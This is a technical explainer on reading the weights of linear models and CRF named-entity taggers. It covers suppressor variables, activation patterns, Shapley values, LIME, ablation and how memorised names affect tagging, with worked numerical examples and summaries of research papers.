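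Shin and colleagues then blocked the weight changes that affected how the model processed text alone. Accuracy stayed almost the same on the original kind of question, at 89.2%, and rose to 64.3% on the different test, so the model had not needed the wording to do well. The parallel with taggers is incomplete, because on the original questions the video contributed more after ordinary training than before.

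Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use a similar effect on purpose in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Like the strong variable in the 2006 experiment, the instruction was present in training and absent in the test. Tan and colleagues suggest that it made the Spanish less surprising to the model, which reduced the pressure to learn it as a general habit. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, but it did not have this effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

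## Can a feature with a large weight say nothing about the label?

Yes, training can give a large weight to a feature that has no statistical relation to the label, because it cancels noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is the opposite of an undertrained cue, which is informative but has a small weight.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the effect with two channels of a brain recording:

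x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the brain activity that a researcher wants to detect, and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, that masks it. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves exactly s, so the best weights are +1 and −1. The second channel, x₂, contains none of the brain activity, and a classifier that had only x₂ could do no better than chance. But anyone who read only the weights would conclude that both channels pick up the activity equally well.

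The suppressor's weight can also be larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. If x₂ picked up the disturbance at a third of its strength in x₁, its weight would have to be −3. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for two features with normally distributed noise. The suppressor's weight divided by the informative feature's weight is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations.

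Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then has to correct each reading for the patient's age, so age gets a weight although it is unrelated to the disease.

### Capital letters at the start of a sentence

The same thing can happen in a tagger. In this invented example, a fifth of tokens are entities, both at the start of a sentence and elsewhere. Every token at the start of a sentence has a capital letter. Elsewhere, 95% of entities and 5% of other tokens have one. The labels of neighbouring tokens do not affect each other, so the transition weights are zero.

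Of every 100 tokens that do not start a sentence, 20 are entities, 19 of them capitalised, and 80 are other tokens, 4 of them capitalised. This gives three kinds of token:

| Token | Share that are entities | Log odds of "entity" |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere, lower case | 1 in 77 (1.3%) | −4.331 |
| Elsewhere, capitalised | 19 in 23 (82.6%) | +1.558 |
| Start of a sentence, capitalised | 1 in 5 (20%) | −1.386 |

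A tagger with a bias and two attributes can match all three values exactly. The bias is −4.331. A weight of +5.889 on "is capitalised" takes the value from the first row to the second, and a weight of −2.944 on "starts a sentence" takes it from the second row to the third. Each of these two weights is the attribute's weight for "entity" minus its weight for O.

Entities are exactly as common at the start of a sentence as elsewhere, yet the start-of-sentence feature has a weight of −2.944, which multiplies the odds of an entity by exp(−2.944), or one nineteenth. The weight is large because it compares only capitalised tokens, of which 82.6% are entities elsewhere but only 20% at the start of a sentence. A capital letter is good evidence of an entity in the middle of a sentence but useless at the start, so the negative weight cancels that evidence there.

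The sign of the "starts a sentence" weight depends on how the developer defined the capital-letter attribute. If that attribute holds only for tokens that do not start a sentence, its weight is still +5.889, but "starts a sentence" must have a weight of +2.944 to get from −4.331 to −1.386. The start of a sentence then counts for entities instead of against them, although the tagger gives every token the same probabilities as before.

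The attribute is unrelated to the label, but deleting it would make the tagger less accurate. If one token in 20 starts a sentence, deletion raises the error rate over all tokens from 5.75% to 8.75%. The extra errors are ordinary sentence-opening words that the tagger labels as entities.

### Is this happening in the Spanish tagger?

ELI5's first Spanish tagger has a similar pattern of weights. For O, the start of a sentence has a weight of +3.116 and title case has −6.166, so the first cancels about half of the second, as in the invented example. The comparison between O and B-LOC fits that example less closely. B-LOC's weight for the start of a sentence is too small to appear in the printed list, so it is between −0.39 and +0.39. The start of a sentence therefore favours O over B-LOC by 2.7 to 3.5, while title case favours B-LOC over O by 8.70.

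It is only a hypothesis that the start of a sentence is a suppressor here, and the code suggests another explanation. A first token has no previous token, so the code replaces all the previous word's attributes with the start-of-sentence attribute. A first token also has no incoming transition. After an O, the transition weight to O is 1.08 higher than the weight to B-LOC, but this difference doesn't apply to a first token. Some of the +3.116 may make up for these missing terms.

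Names may also be more or less common at the start of a sentence than elsewhere, in which case the start-of-sentence attribute would be informative. The first training sentence, for example, begins with *Melbourne*. Counting the labels of first tokens and other tokens would settle this. A developer could also restrict the title-case attribute to later tokens and train again to find out how much of the weight comes from suppression. If suppression is the main cause, the start-of-sentence weight for O should fall sharply or turn negative.

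### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A forward model describes how hidden signals produce the measurements:

x = A s + ε

Here x is the list of measurements, s the list of signals and ε the noise. Each column of A is an activation pattern, which shows how strongly one signal appears in each measurement. A backward model, such as a classifier, goes from the measurements to an estimate of the signals:

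ŝ = Wᵀ x

The weights, which are the columns of W, have to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise. You can't tell from a single weight whether it is amplifying signal or cancelling noise.

Every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signals. Haufe and colleagues prove that its patterns are

A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

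With only one signal, the last factor is a single number that rescales the whole pattern, so each entry in the pattern is proportional to the covariance of the corresponding measurement with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is s, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

Their numerical example has two classes of equal size, with average measurements of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second measurement has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate them on its own. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the second measurement twice the weight of the first. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone.

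The pattern follows from one multiplication. Over both classes together, the variance of the first measurement is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, and the other entries stay the same:

- First measurement: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
- Second measurement: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 channels on a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets and compared the weights and the patterns with the true map of the signal:

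| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights varied little between datasets, and a significance test would have found them different from zero. Bootstrap intervals therefore do not guard against suppressors. Regularisation helped in this simulation, but a sparse model can keep a suppressor like any other useful feature.

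Weights and patterns differ because features are correlated, but removing the correlations before training does not always eliminate a suppressor's influence. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses several ways of removing correlations. Whitening, which replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them, left the suppressor with a nonzero weight. Of these methods, only partial regression, which subtracts from a feature what other features predict, removed the suppressor's influence.

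### A pattern for taggers

A tagger's attributes are either 0 or 1, and its natural output is the marginal, the probability it gives to a label at a token. Write a for the attribute, pₖ for the marginal of label k, and E for an average over all tokens. The covariance then simplifies, because a pₖ is zero wherever the attribute is absent:

Cov(a, pₖ) = E[a pₖ] − E[a] E[pₖ] = P(a) × (E[pₖ where a holds] − E[pₖ])

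To compute it, run the tagger on a text and average the marginal of k over the tokens that have the attribute. Subtract the average over all tokens, and multiply by the share of tokens that have the attribute. For the invented tagger, with one token in 20 starting a sentence, this gives:

| Attribute | Contrast | Share of tokens | Average probability of "entity" | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is capitalised | +5.889 | 0.269 | 0.709 | +0.137 |
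| Starts a sentence | −2.944 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0 |

The overall average probability is 0.200, so the start of a sentence gets a pattern of exactly zero.

Using marginals in the formula, rather than sums of weights, changes the result. The average log odds are −1.386 at the start of a sentence and −2.976 elsewhere, so a pattern based on log odds would wrongly make the start of a sentence look like evidence for an entity. Average log odds do not follow average probabilities, and the very low log odds of lower-case tokens pull down the average for positions after the start.

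The formula has a precedent in genetics. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier method for DNA sequences, which takes a model's average score when a given substring is present and subtracts its overall average score. The paper's own measure, FIRM, works with any numerical output. For an attribute that holds at a share p of the tokens, FIRM equals the average output with the attribute minus the average without it, times √(p(1 − p)). The covariance multiplies the same difference by p(1 − p), which penalises rare attributes more. If an attribute holds at one token in 10,000, its covariance cannot exceed 0.0001, even if it marks an entity every time. For rare words, printing the difference between the averages, along with the number of tokens, is therefore better.

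Patterns also avoid several of the earlier problems with weights. Moving a constant between weights doesn't change the marginals, so it doesn't change the patterns. Identical attributes each get the full pattern, however training divides the weight between them. In the third version of the *tell* example, the cue "previous word is tell" had a weight of only 0.47, but the tagger gives the word after *tell* a probability above 0.999 of being a name when the dictionary also lists it. The pattern would show that the cue is good.

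The drawback is that we may learn little about the tagger from a pattern. Training without a penalty makes the expected counts match the observed counts, so the pattern on the training text is the same as one computed from the human labels without a tagger. An L2 penalty changes this only slightly. With a σ² of 10, a weight of 3 leaves a gap of 0.3 tokens between the two counts. Haufe and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers trained by ordinary least squares, whose patterns are proportional to the covariance of each measurement with the true label.

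Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, insist on computing patterns from the model's output, because patterns computed from the true label would explain the task and not the model. For a lightly penalised CRF, the choice matters only on new text or if training stopped early.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from suppressors. Haufe and colleagues conclude that people should not interpret a classifier's weights as information about the brain. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

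*Explainable AI needs formalization* extends the criticism to most popular ways of explaining a model. It proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically related to the label. Weights, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all fail to meet it. The paper argues that people need this property whenever they use explanations to check a model, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, the weight alone doesn't show whether the attribute predicts job performance in the training data or the model uses it to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

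One argument for reading weights is that they correctly describe what the model computes. In the invented tagger, the start-of-sentence feature divides the odds by 19, and removing it causes errors. Its pattern of zero does not show this effect. A pattern can also be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and argue that the right choice between them depends on the purpose. One version breaks the correlations between features and, for a linear model, gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average. The other keeps the correlations. When they left body mass index out of a linear model trained to predict deaths within five years, the version that keeps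 the correlations still gave body mass index some of the credit.

They then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers would default, and the researchers lowered each applicant's predicted risk by resetting the highest-ranked features to their average values. The version based on weights lowered it much more because it chose features that the model used. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With an L1 model, the version that kept the correlations found more of those 40 genes. Training with both L1 and L2 improved the version based on weights by a similar amount, and took seconds instead of hours.

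These experiments support the distinction between the two purposes, but they do not show that keeping correlations solves the suppressor problem. Wilming and colleagues prove that this version of Shapley values also gives credit to suppressors. The gene experiment tested whether a method could find informative genes that the model had left out, which is a different problem.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* also questions what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In one example, x₁ is the label minus x₂, and the model adds x₁ and x₂. The output is always the label, which is statistically independent of x₂, even though x₂ has a weight of 1. Changing x₂ alone would change the output, but in the data x₁ always changes with it. The invented tagger has the same ambiguity. The start of a sentence has a negative weight, but moving a lower-case word there also gives it a capital letter, so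 the tagger's probability that it is an entity rises from 1.3% to 20%.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, separate the two meanings precisely. For a backward model, a feature is relevant if it is related to the label once all the other features are known. For a forward model, it is relevant if it is related to the label by itself. A suppressor is therefore relevant only for the backward model, while a feature that repeats what a better feature already shows is relevant only for the forward model. Weichwald and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of model because each leaves out information that the other contains.

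For a tagger, this means printing the contrast and the pattern side by side:

| | Pattern far from zero | Pattern near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Large contrast** | A cue for or against the label that the tagger uses, such as a capital letter | Possibly a suppressor, such as the start of a sentence |
| **Small contrast** | An informative cue that other features cover, such as *tell* | No sign that the attribute matters |

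A contrast is only a rough guide to the first condition, because penalties shrink weights and overlapping attributes share them.

Studies of real taggers fall on both sides of this dispute. The thesis on German tweets used weights to find out why the tagger had missed an opinion, and weights are the right tool for that. Estes and Hench used weights to advise students of medieval verse. Their advice makes a claim about the verse itself, so it would have been better to check it with counts or patterns.

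Suppressors also make it harder to find faults in the data. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses image classifiers that give importance to a watermark. The classifier may have learned a shortcut because the watermark predicts the label, or it may only be removing the watermark's effect on the rest of the image. In the second case, its accuracy need not fall on images without watermarks. An odd word near the top of a tagger's list could also be a suppressor rather than an artefact, and counting how often it occurs with each label in the training data would help to tell which.

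### How common are false positives?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, suspected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen unusually noisy examples. For realistic noise, they used real recordings from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, which they divided at random into two imaginary conditions, A and B. They added an artificial signal to the A recordings, so they knew exactly which electrodes contained it. They varied the number of these electrodes from 2 to all 38, and the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the noise.

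They then trained two linear classifiers and ranked the electrodes by weight. One was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and the other was a sparse method that selects whole electrodes. Both gave weight to electrodes that carried no signal, but only when the signal at the others was weak. Such electrodes rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present at many electrodes. By contrast, testing each electrode separately produced false positives when the signal was strong.

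The two researchers conclude that weights can sometimes reliably indicate the signal, but admit that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is one of those cases. The study used noise from one patient, and in real recordings the signal is often present at only 2% to 20% of the electrodes. The result may also depend on the classifier. In Wilming and colleagues' formula, the suppressor's relative weight depends only on the noise, so a stronger signal would not reduce it. A support vector machine benefits less from cancelling noise once the signal alone separates the classes, which may be why the false positives disappeared.

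The result is less reassuring for taggers, because the start of a sentence makes capital letters uninformative at a known position rather than adding random noise to them. If capitals became more reliable elsewhere, with 99% of entities and 1% of other tokens capitalised, the exact weight for the start of a sentence would grow in size from −2.94 to −4.60, because this suppressor would have to offset a stronger cue.

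## Do the largest weights decide most of the labels?

The largest weights usually do not decide most of the labels. A weight gives the change in a label's score at a token where the attribute holds, but not how many tokens have the attribute or whether any of them would get a different label without it. Many of the largest weights belong to single words, and a rare word can affect only a few labels.

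### Weight, contribution and effect

A feature's contribution at a token is its weight times the value of its attribute there. If the attribute is either 0 or 1, the contribution is either the full weight or zero. The average contribution is the mean over all tokens in a text, which for a 0-or-1 attribute equals the weight times the share of tokens that have the attribute. Contributions, like weights, are meaningful only when compared between labels, so it is best to calculate them from contrasts.

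A feature's effect on the output is separate from the size of its weight. One way to measure this effect is to set the feature's weight to zero, leave the rest of the tagger unchanged and count the labels that change. (Retraining without the feature would let other weights compensate for its absence.) The table uses an invented text of 10,000 tokens with the labels "entity" and O. The transition weights are zero, and the contrasts compare "entity" with O.

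| Attribute | Contrast | Tokens with the attribute | Average contribution | Labels that change without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word is *quito* | +9 | 2 | +0.0018 | 2 |
| Is all capitals | +3 | 150 | +0.045 | 100 |
| Is a comma | −6 | 600 | −0.36 | 0 |

*Quito* has the largest contrast and commas have the largest average contribution, but capitals change the most labels. The other features give *quito* log odds of −4, so its own weight decides the label, but this happens only twice. For 100 of the tokens in capitals, the other features give log odds of −2, and the +3 from capitals raises this to +1. The other 50 are familiar names that the tagger would label as entities anyway. The other features give commas log odds of −3, so the tagger would label them O even without the comma weight.

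Average contribution therefore corrects for frequency but can still exaggerate a feature's importance. The bias attribute is an extreme case. It is present at every token, so its average contribution equals its whole contrast, even if few labels depend on it.

Researchers often use each word's contribution to explain a linear classifier's decision about one document. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) calculates this by multiplying the word's coefficient by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. It ranks only words in the document, and lists those for and against the predicted class separately. A rare word with a large coefficient therefore appears only in explanations of the few documents that contain it.

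*Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023) uses coefficients to describe a classifier as a whole and coefficients times feature values to explain single documents. It argues that, when feature values are positive, a larger absolute weight means a larger contribution. This holds only if the features have similar values.

### Why rare words get large weights

Exceptions usually limit the weight of a common attribute. For example, many capitalised tokens are not organisations, which keeps down the weight of capitalisation for B-ORG. But if a name occurs twice in training, both times as B-ORG, raising its weight for that label always improves the fit, so only the penalty limits it.

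The settings of sklearn-crfsuite's final Spanish tagger, a c1 of 0.303 and a c2 of 0.0615, make it possible to calculate how much weight one example can support. In a fully trained tagger with both penalties, a positive weight w satisfies

observed count − expected count = c1 + 2 × c2 × w

The gap on the left cannot exceed the number of times the feature occurs in training. A feature that occurs once can therefore have a weight of up to (1 − 0.303) / 0.123, or about 5.67. Of the 30 highest state weights in the tutorial, 27 are below this limit. Some of these 27, such as the weight for the start of a sentence, clearly come from many examples, but a feature that occurs only once could have a weight just as large.

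The weight of +11.01 for *efe-cantabria* requires a gap of 1.66, so the name must have occurred as B-ORG at least twice. The weight of −8.22 for O with title case corresponds to a gap of only 1.3 tokens, summed over all title-case tokens in the training text. These figures are approximate because the tutorial stopped training after at most 100 rounds.

The same tagger has weights of +4.36 for B-LOC and −4.30 for O after the word *celebrarán* ("will hold"). The difference of 8.66 multiplies the odds of B-LOC against O by nearly 5,800, but only at tokens that follow this form of the verb.

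### Attributes on different scales

Real-valued attributes add another difficulty, because their weights depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the length of a word in characters has a weight of 0.2. If the developer measures length in tens of characters instead, a weight of 2.0 gives the same scores. The length of an eight-letter word contributes 1.6 in both cases, but the feature ranks much higher by weight when length is measured in tens.

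If training penalises large weights, the choice of unit can also change the trained tagger. The second version needs a weight ten times as large for the same contribution, so it incurs a larger penalty and may end up contributing less.

In the model of eye movements by Hara and colleagues, the largest weight for skipping a word, 2.00, is on the reciprocal of the word's length. If the model used the reciprocal without rescaling, this feature contributes 1.0 for a two-letter word and 0.2 for a ten-letter word. The weight for stopping at the last word of a line is only 1.33, but it applies in full, so it contributes more than the length feature whenever that last word has two or more letters.

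Sutton and McCallum suggest rescaling real-valued attributes to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or dividing their range into bins. After rescaling, a weight is the change in score when the attribute rises by one standard deviation, which makes weights easier to compare. But an attribute's average contribution over the training text is then zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Averaging absolute contributions avoids this.

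### A feature can change the next token's label

A feature in a CRF can also change labels at tokens where its own contribution is zero. For example, suppose a sequence has two tokens, each labelled E (entity) or O. Token 1 scores −1 for E before a feature adds 3. Token 2 scores −1 for E, and the transition from E to E adds 1.5. All other scores are zero.

| Labels | Score with the feature | Probability | Score without it | Probability |
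|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, O | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.427 |
| O, E | −1 | 0.018 | −1 | 0.157 |
| E, O | 2 | 0.353 | −1 | 0.157 |
| E, E | 2.5 | 0.582 | −0.5 | 0.259 |

Adding the feature changes the best sequence from O, O to E, E. Although the feature belongs to token 1, it also changes token 2's label and raises that token's marginal for E from 0.42 to 0.60.

Token 2's own score favours O throughout. If token 2 stood alone, its probability of E would be exp(−1) / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.27. Someone who tried to explain its label from the features active at token 2 would find only evidence against the label the tagger chose. The thesis on German tweets describes a similar case, in which the first word's score decided the labels of a whole tweet.

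### How much a marginal responds to a weight

A general rule gives the effect of a small change in any weight on any marginal. Write F for the number of times the feature occurs in a label sequence, and E[F] for its expected value under the tagger's probabilities. Then

∂ log p(yₜ = k) / ∂w = E[F given yₜ = k] − E[F]

For a given text, the slope is the feature's expected count among sequences that have label k at token t, minus its expected count among all sequences.

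The rule comes from differentiating the logarithm of the marginal. The marginal is Zₖ / Z, where Zₖ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all sequences that have label k at token t, so its logarithm is log Zₖ − log Z. The derivative of each logarithm with respect to the feature's weight is the feature's expected count over the sequences in that sum, and these expected counts are the rule's two terms. Sutton and McCallum obtain the same kind of difference for training a CRF when some labels are unknown. They fix the known labels in the first term and leave all labels free in the second. Here only the label at token t is fixed, so two runs of the forward-backward algorithm are enough.

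In the two-token example, the feature occurs whenever token 1 has the label E. When the feature's weight is 3, the probability that token 1 is E is 0.971 if token 2 is also E, and 0.935 overall. The slope for token 2 is the difference, 0.036, so raising the weight by 0.1 raises token 2's marginal probability of E by about 0.4% of its value. When the weight is zero, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.42, so the same increase raises the marginal by about 2%.

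A large weight can have a small slope when the tagger already assigns a probability near 1 to the label that the weight supports. If all transition weights are zero, the labels are independent, so the slope is zero for every other token.

The rule applies only to small changes. If the weight drops from 3 to zero, the slope at 3 predicts a marginal of 0.54 for token 2, but the true value is 0.42. Removing the weight and recomputing the marginals is a safer way to find its whole effect.

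### Do memorised names help on new text?

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, measured how often names from the training text recur in new text and how well taggers handle new names. They trained three taggers on news, broadcasts, weblogs, tweets and other text. One was a plain CRF from CRFsuite, with attributes for nearby words, word shapes, prefixes and suffixes. They called a name in the test text "seen" if the same form was a name in the training text.

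The CRF's F1, averaged over 19 test sets, was 75.0 on seen names and 45.6 on unseen ones. Most of the difference came from missed names. The CRF found 67% of seen names and 37% of unseen ones, while its precision fell less, from 90% to 74%.

These averages conceal large differences between kinds of text. The table adds the CRF that Sarkar and colleagues trained on the *Mahābhārata*:

| Test text | Share of names unseen | Seen names found | Unseen names found |
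|---|---|---|---|
| English news (CoNLL-2003) | 50% | 90.0% | 76.8% |
| English weblogs (ACE) | 85% | 60.7% | 15.4% |
| Sanskrit epic | 50% | 71.9% | 8.8% |

These figures imply that about 46% of the names the CRF correctly found in the news text were unseen, compared with 11% in the Sanskrit epic. Memorising whole names cannot explain the CRF's success on that 46%. Capital letters probably account for some of the difference, since the Sanskrit text was in Devanagari, which has none. Sarkar and colleagues also chose their test verses to include rare names.

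The gap between seen and unseen names probably overstates the value of memorisation, because names that recur may be easier to find for other reasons. Gemini 3 Flash, which Sarkar and colleagues did not train on their data, found 86.3% of the seen names and 67.2% of the unseen ones. Some of this 19-point gap could arise because the seen names are easier, although the model's prompts included five similar training verses, which may sometimes have contained the same name, and the epic may have been in its pretraining data.

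Memorised words help most when the new text resembles the training text. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, tested a simple lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label in training and labels unknown words O. They compared it with a neural tagger that has a CRF layer, and with a version of that tagger that used only the words around each token:

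| F1 over tokens | CoNLL-2003 news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 |
| Surrounding words only | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Full neural tagger | 91.0 | 63.6 |

All three had learned from the CoNLL-2003 news text. The lookup table did better than context alone on both tests, which supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the tagger succeeds mainly because of the names themselves. But the lookup table found only 28.5% of the name tokens in Wikipedia, half its share in the news. Context also has limits, since people usually failed too when they tried to guess a name's type from its context in cases the context-only tagger had got wrong.

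Memorised names become useless more quickly in some kinds of text than in others. Augenstein and colleagues found that the names in one large news collection covered between 35% and 57% of the name mentions in three others. Among four collections of tweets, coverage never exceeded 16.2%.

In biomedicine, exact names may recur even less. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) measures the overlap between training and test texts as the number of distinct items they share divided by the number found in either. In the JNLPBA benchmark, the overlap is 35.9% for all words but only 6.6% for complete names. A CRF's features memorise single tokens, though, so complete names are not quite the right unit. In the CellLink benchmark, the overlap is 9.1% for complete names and 27.9% for the tokens inside them, so a memorised token can help the CRF tag a name it has not seen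 before.

The effect of common attributes is easiest to see when they are missing from the test data. Augenstein and colleagues trained the same kind of CRF on a large news collection and tested it on broadcast transcripts in which all names were in lower case. Its F1 was zero, compared with 31.9 for a CRF trained on similar transcripts. Lower case removes the word-shape cues, but it can also prevent matches with memorised names, so the result does not separate the two effects.

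Recent evidence on language models is less direct. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* tests whether eight models rely on pairs of names and labels that they memorised in pretraining. It replaced labels such as LOC and ORG with arbitrary letters before fine-tuning the models. Their average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and the paper concludes that they do not depend on memorised pairs. But the names were still in the fine-tuning data, so the models could have memorised them again with the new letters. The experiment therefore does not contradict the gap that Sarkar and colleagues found between seen and unseen names.

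### Reading summed scores in a clinical tagger

Developers can also add up the contributions of a whole group of features. Tao, Godefroy and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Feature Representation for Clinical Text Concept Extraction*, did this for a tagger that marks diagnoses, drugs and reasons for prescriptions. The tagger uses a neural network that processes the text and a set of hand-built features, such as lists of drugs and diseases and cue words for negation. A dense layer mixes the hand-built features before they reach the final CRF layer, so the CRF layer has no separate weight for each of them.

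Tao and colleagues instead examined the label scores that enter the CRF layer, which they call potential scores. For every word in the test texts, they split these scores into a part from the neural network and a part from the hand-built features, then compared the two. The neural part had the higher average in all five of their datasets, but the hand-built part always contributed.

The accuracy figures broadly agree. These are F1 scores for two of the datasets:

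| Tagger | Diagnoses | Drug–disease relations |
|---|---|---|
| CRF with hand-built features | 82.0 | 42.3 |
| Neural network with CRF layer | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| Both combined | 85.3 | 51.9 |

An average over the test words accounts for how often each feature occurs, which a list of weights does not. But a feature can have a high average score without having a large effect on the labels, so here too differences in score between labels would be a better measure.

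An average can also hide where in a text each group matters. In the notes on prescriptions, the neural tagger did better on the early words, but the CRF with hand-built features did better after about the 40th word.

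## How does reading weights compare with other ways of explaining a tagger?

Reading weights requires only the trained tagger and shows what the tagger adds up. It does not show how much accuracy depends on a feature, which words decided a particular label, or which training sentences led to that label. Other methods address these questions, but they need text to run on, and most also have trouble with correlated features.

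### Choosing what to explain

Unlike a document classifier, which returns one label, a tagger returns a label for every token, and these labels depend on each other. A developer therefore has to choose which output to explain before applying most of the other methods.

A developer can explain the marginal probability of one label at one token, or the probability of a whole entity, such as *New York Times* as an organisation. The entity's probability is the total probability of all label sequences that have B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG at those three tokens and end the name there. The forward-backward algorithm can compute it by summing over only those sequences. The developer can also explain the full labelling of the sentence, but uncertainty about labels elsewhere in the sentence lowers its probability, so the explanation may point to words that have nothing to do with the name.

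The choice can determine whether a feature seems to matter at all. Take the earlier sentence with two tokens, in which a feature adds 3 to the score of E (entity) at token 1 and a transition weight of 1.5 favours E after E:

| Output | Probability with the feature | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 is E | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Both tokens are E | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Token 2 is E, given that token 1 is E | 0.62 | 0.62 |

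In the last row, the label of token 1 is fixed, so the feature can no longer affect token 2. Fixing the neighbouring labels isolates the evidence at the token itself but hides any evidence that reaches it through the transitions.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing one or more features and measuring what changes. The earlier test, which set single weights to zero and counted the changed labels, was ablation without retraining. This method shows how much the existing tagger relies on a feature, and each removal takes one pass over the text.

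Retraining the tagger without a feature shows whether the remaining features can replace it, but this is much slower. At the tutorial's 32 seconds per training run, testing each of the 48,998 state features in ELI5's tagger would take about 18 days. It is more practical to remove whole groups of features, as Sileo and colleagues did with their embedding attributes.

Ablation with and without retraining can lead to opposite conclusions. In the *tell* example, deleting the large dictionary without retraining lowers the probability that a word after *tell* is a name to 0.615, but after retraining the probability is 0.995. The existing tagger therefore relies on the dictionary for these words, even though a tagger trained without it would not need it.

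Testing identical attributes by deleting one at a time can make each one look useless, even though deleting them all would remove their whole effect. In the earlier example, four copies each have a weight of 1.2, for a total of 4.8. Deleting one copy leaves a total of 3.6, and retraining brings it back up to 4.5.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a program shuffles one attribute's values at random among the tokens of a labelled text, instead of removing them. It needs no retraining, but the program has to tag the text again for every shuffle, and several shuffles give a steadier result than one.

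Shuffling does more damage than setting a weight to zero. In the earlier example, setting the +9 contrast for *quito* to zero changed two labels. Shuffling changes those labels too, and also adds 9 at two random tokens, which may become false entities.

Because a tagger's attributes overlap, shuffling one of them produces impossible tokens, such as a comma in title case or a *madrid* that does not end in *rid*. The fall in accuracy then partly reflects how the tagger handles these tokens. Shuffling related attributes together avoids much of this. It also helps when attributes are identical, since shuffling only one copy leaves the others in place.

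### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one output for one input. On a tagger, it could work like this:

1. Choose an output, such as the marginal of B-LOC at *Lima*.
2. Create many variants of the sentence by replacing random words with a placeholder, so that the other tokens keep their positions.
3. Run the tagger on every variant and record the output.
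4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and give more importance to variants that are close to the original sentence.
5. Read the weights of the small model.

LIME also produces a list of weights, but these belong to the words of one sentence. This helps when attributes overlap. Hiding *calle* switches off both the word's own attributes and "previous word is calle" at the next token, so LIME measures their combined effect. LIME also works on neural taggers, because it uses only the tagger's output.

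LIME's random masking has the disadvantage of ignoring which words and attributes normally occur together. Wilming and colleagues point out that, for a linear model and independent random variants, LIME's weights are approximately proportional to the model's own. In that case, LIME produces much the same list as reading the weights directly, but takes longer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the tagger's output for one input. Write d for the number of features, S for a set of features that does not include feature j, and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

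φⱼ = Σ over all S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change when feature j joins the set. The first bracket makes the sum an average of these changes over every order in which the features could join.

For a linear score with independent features, the formula becomes very simple. An unknown feature contributes its weight times its average value, and a known one contributes its weight times its actual value. The change when feature j joins is therefore the same for every S:

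φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

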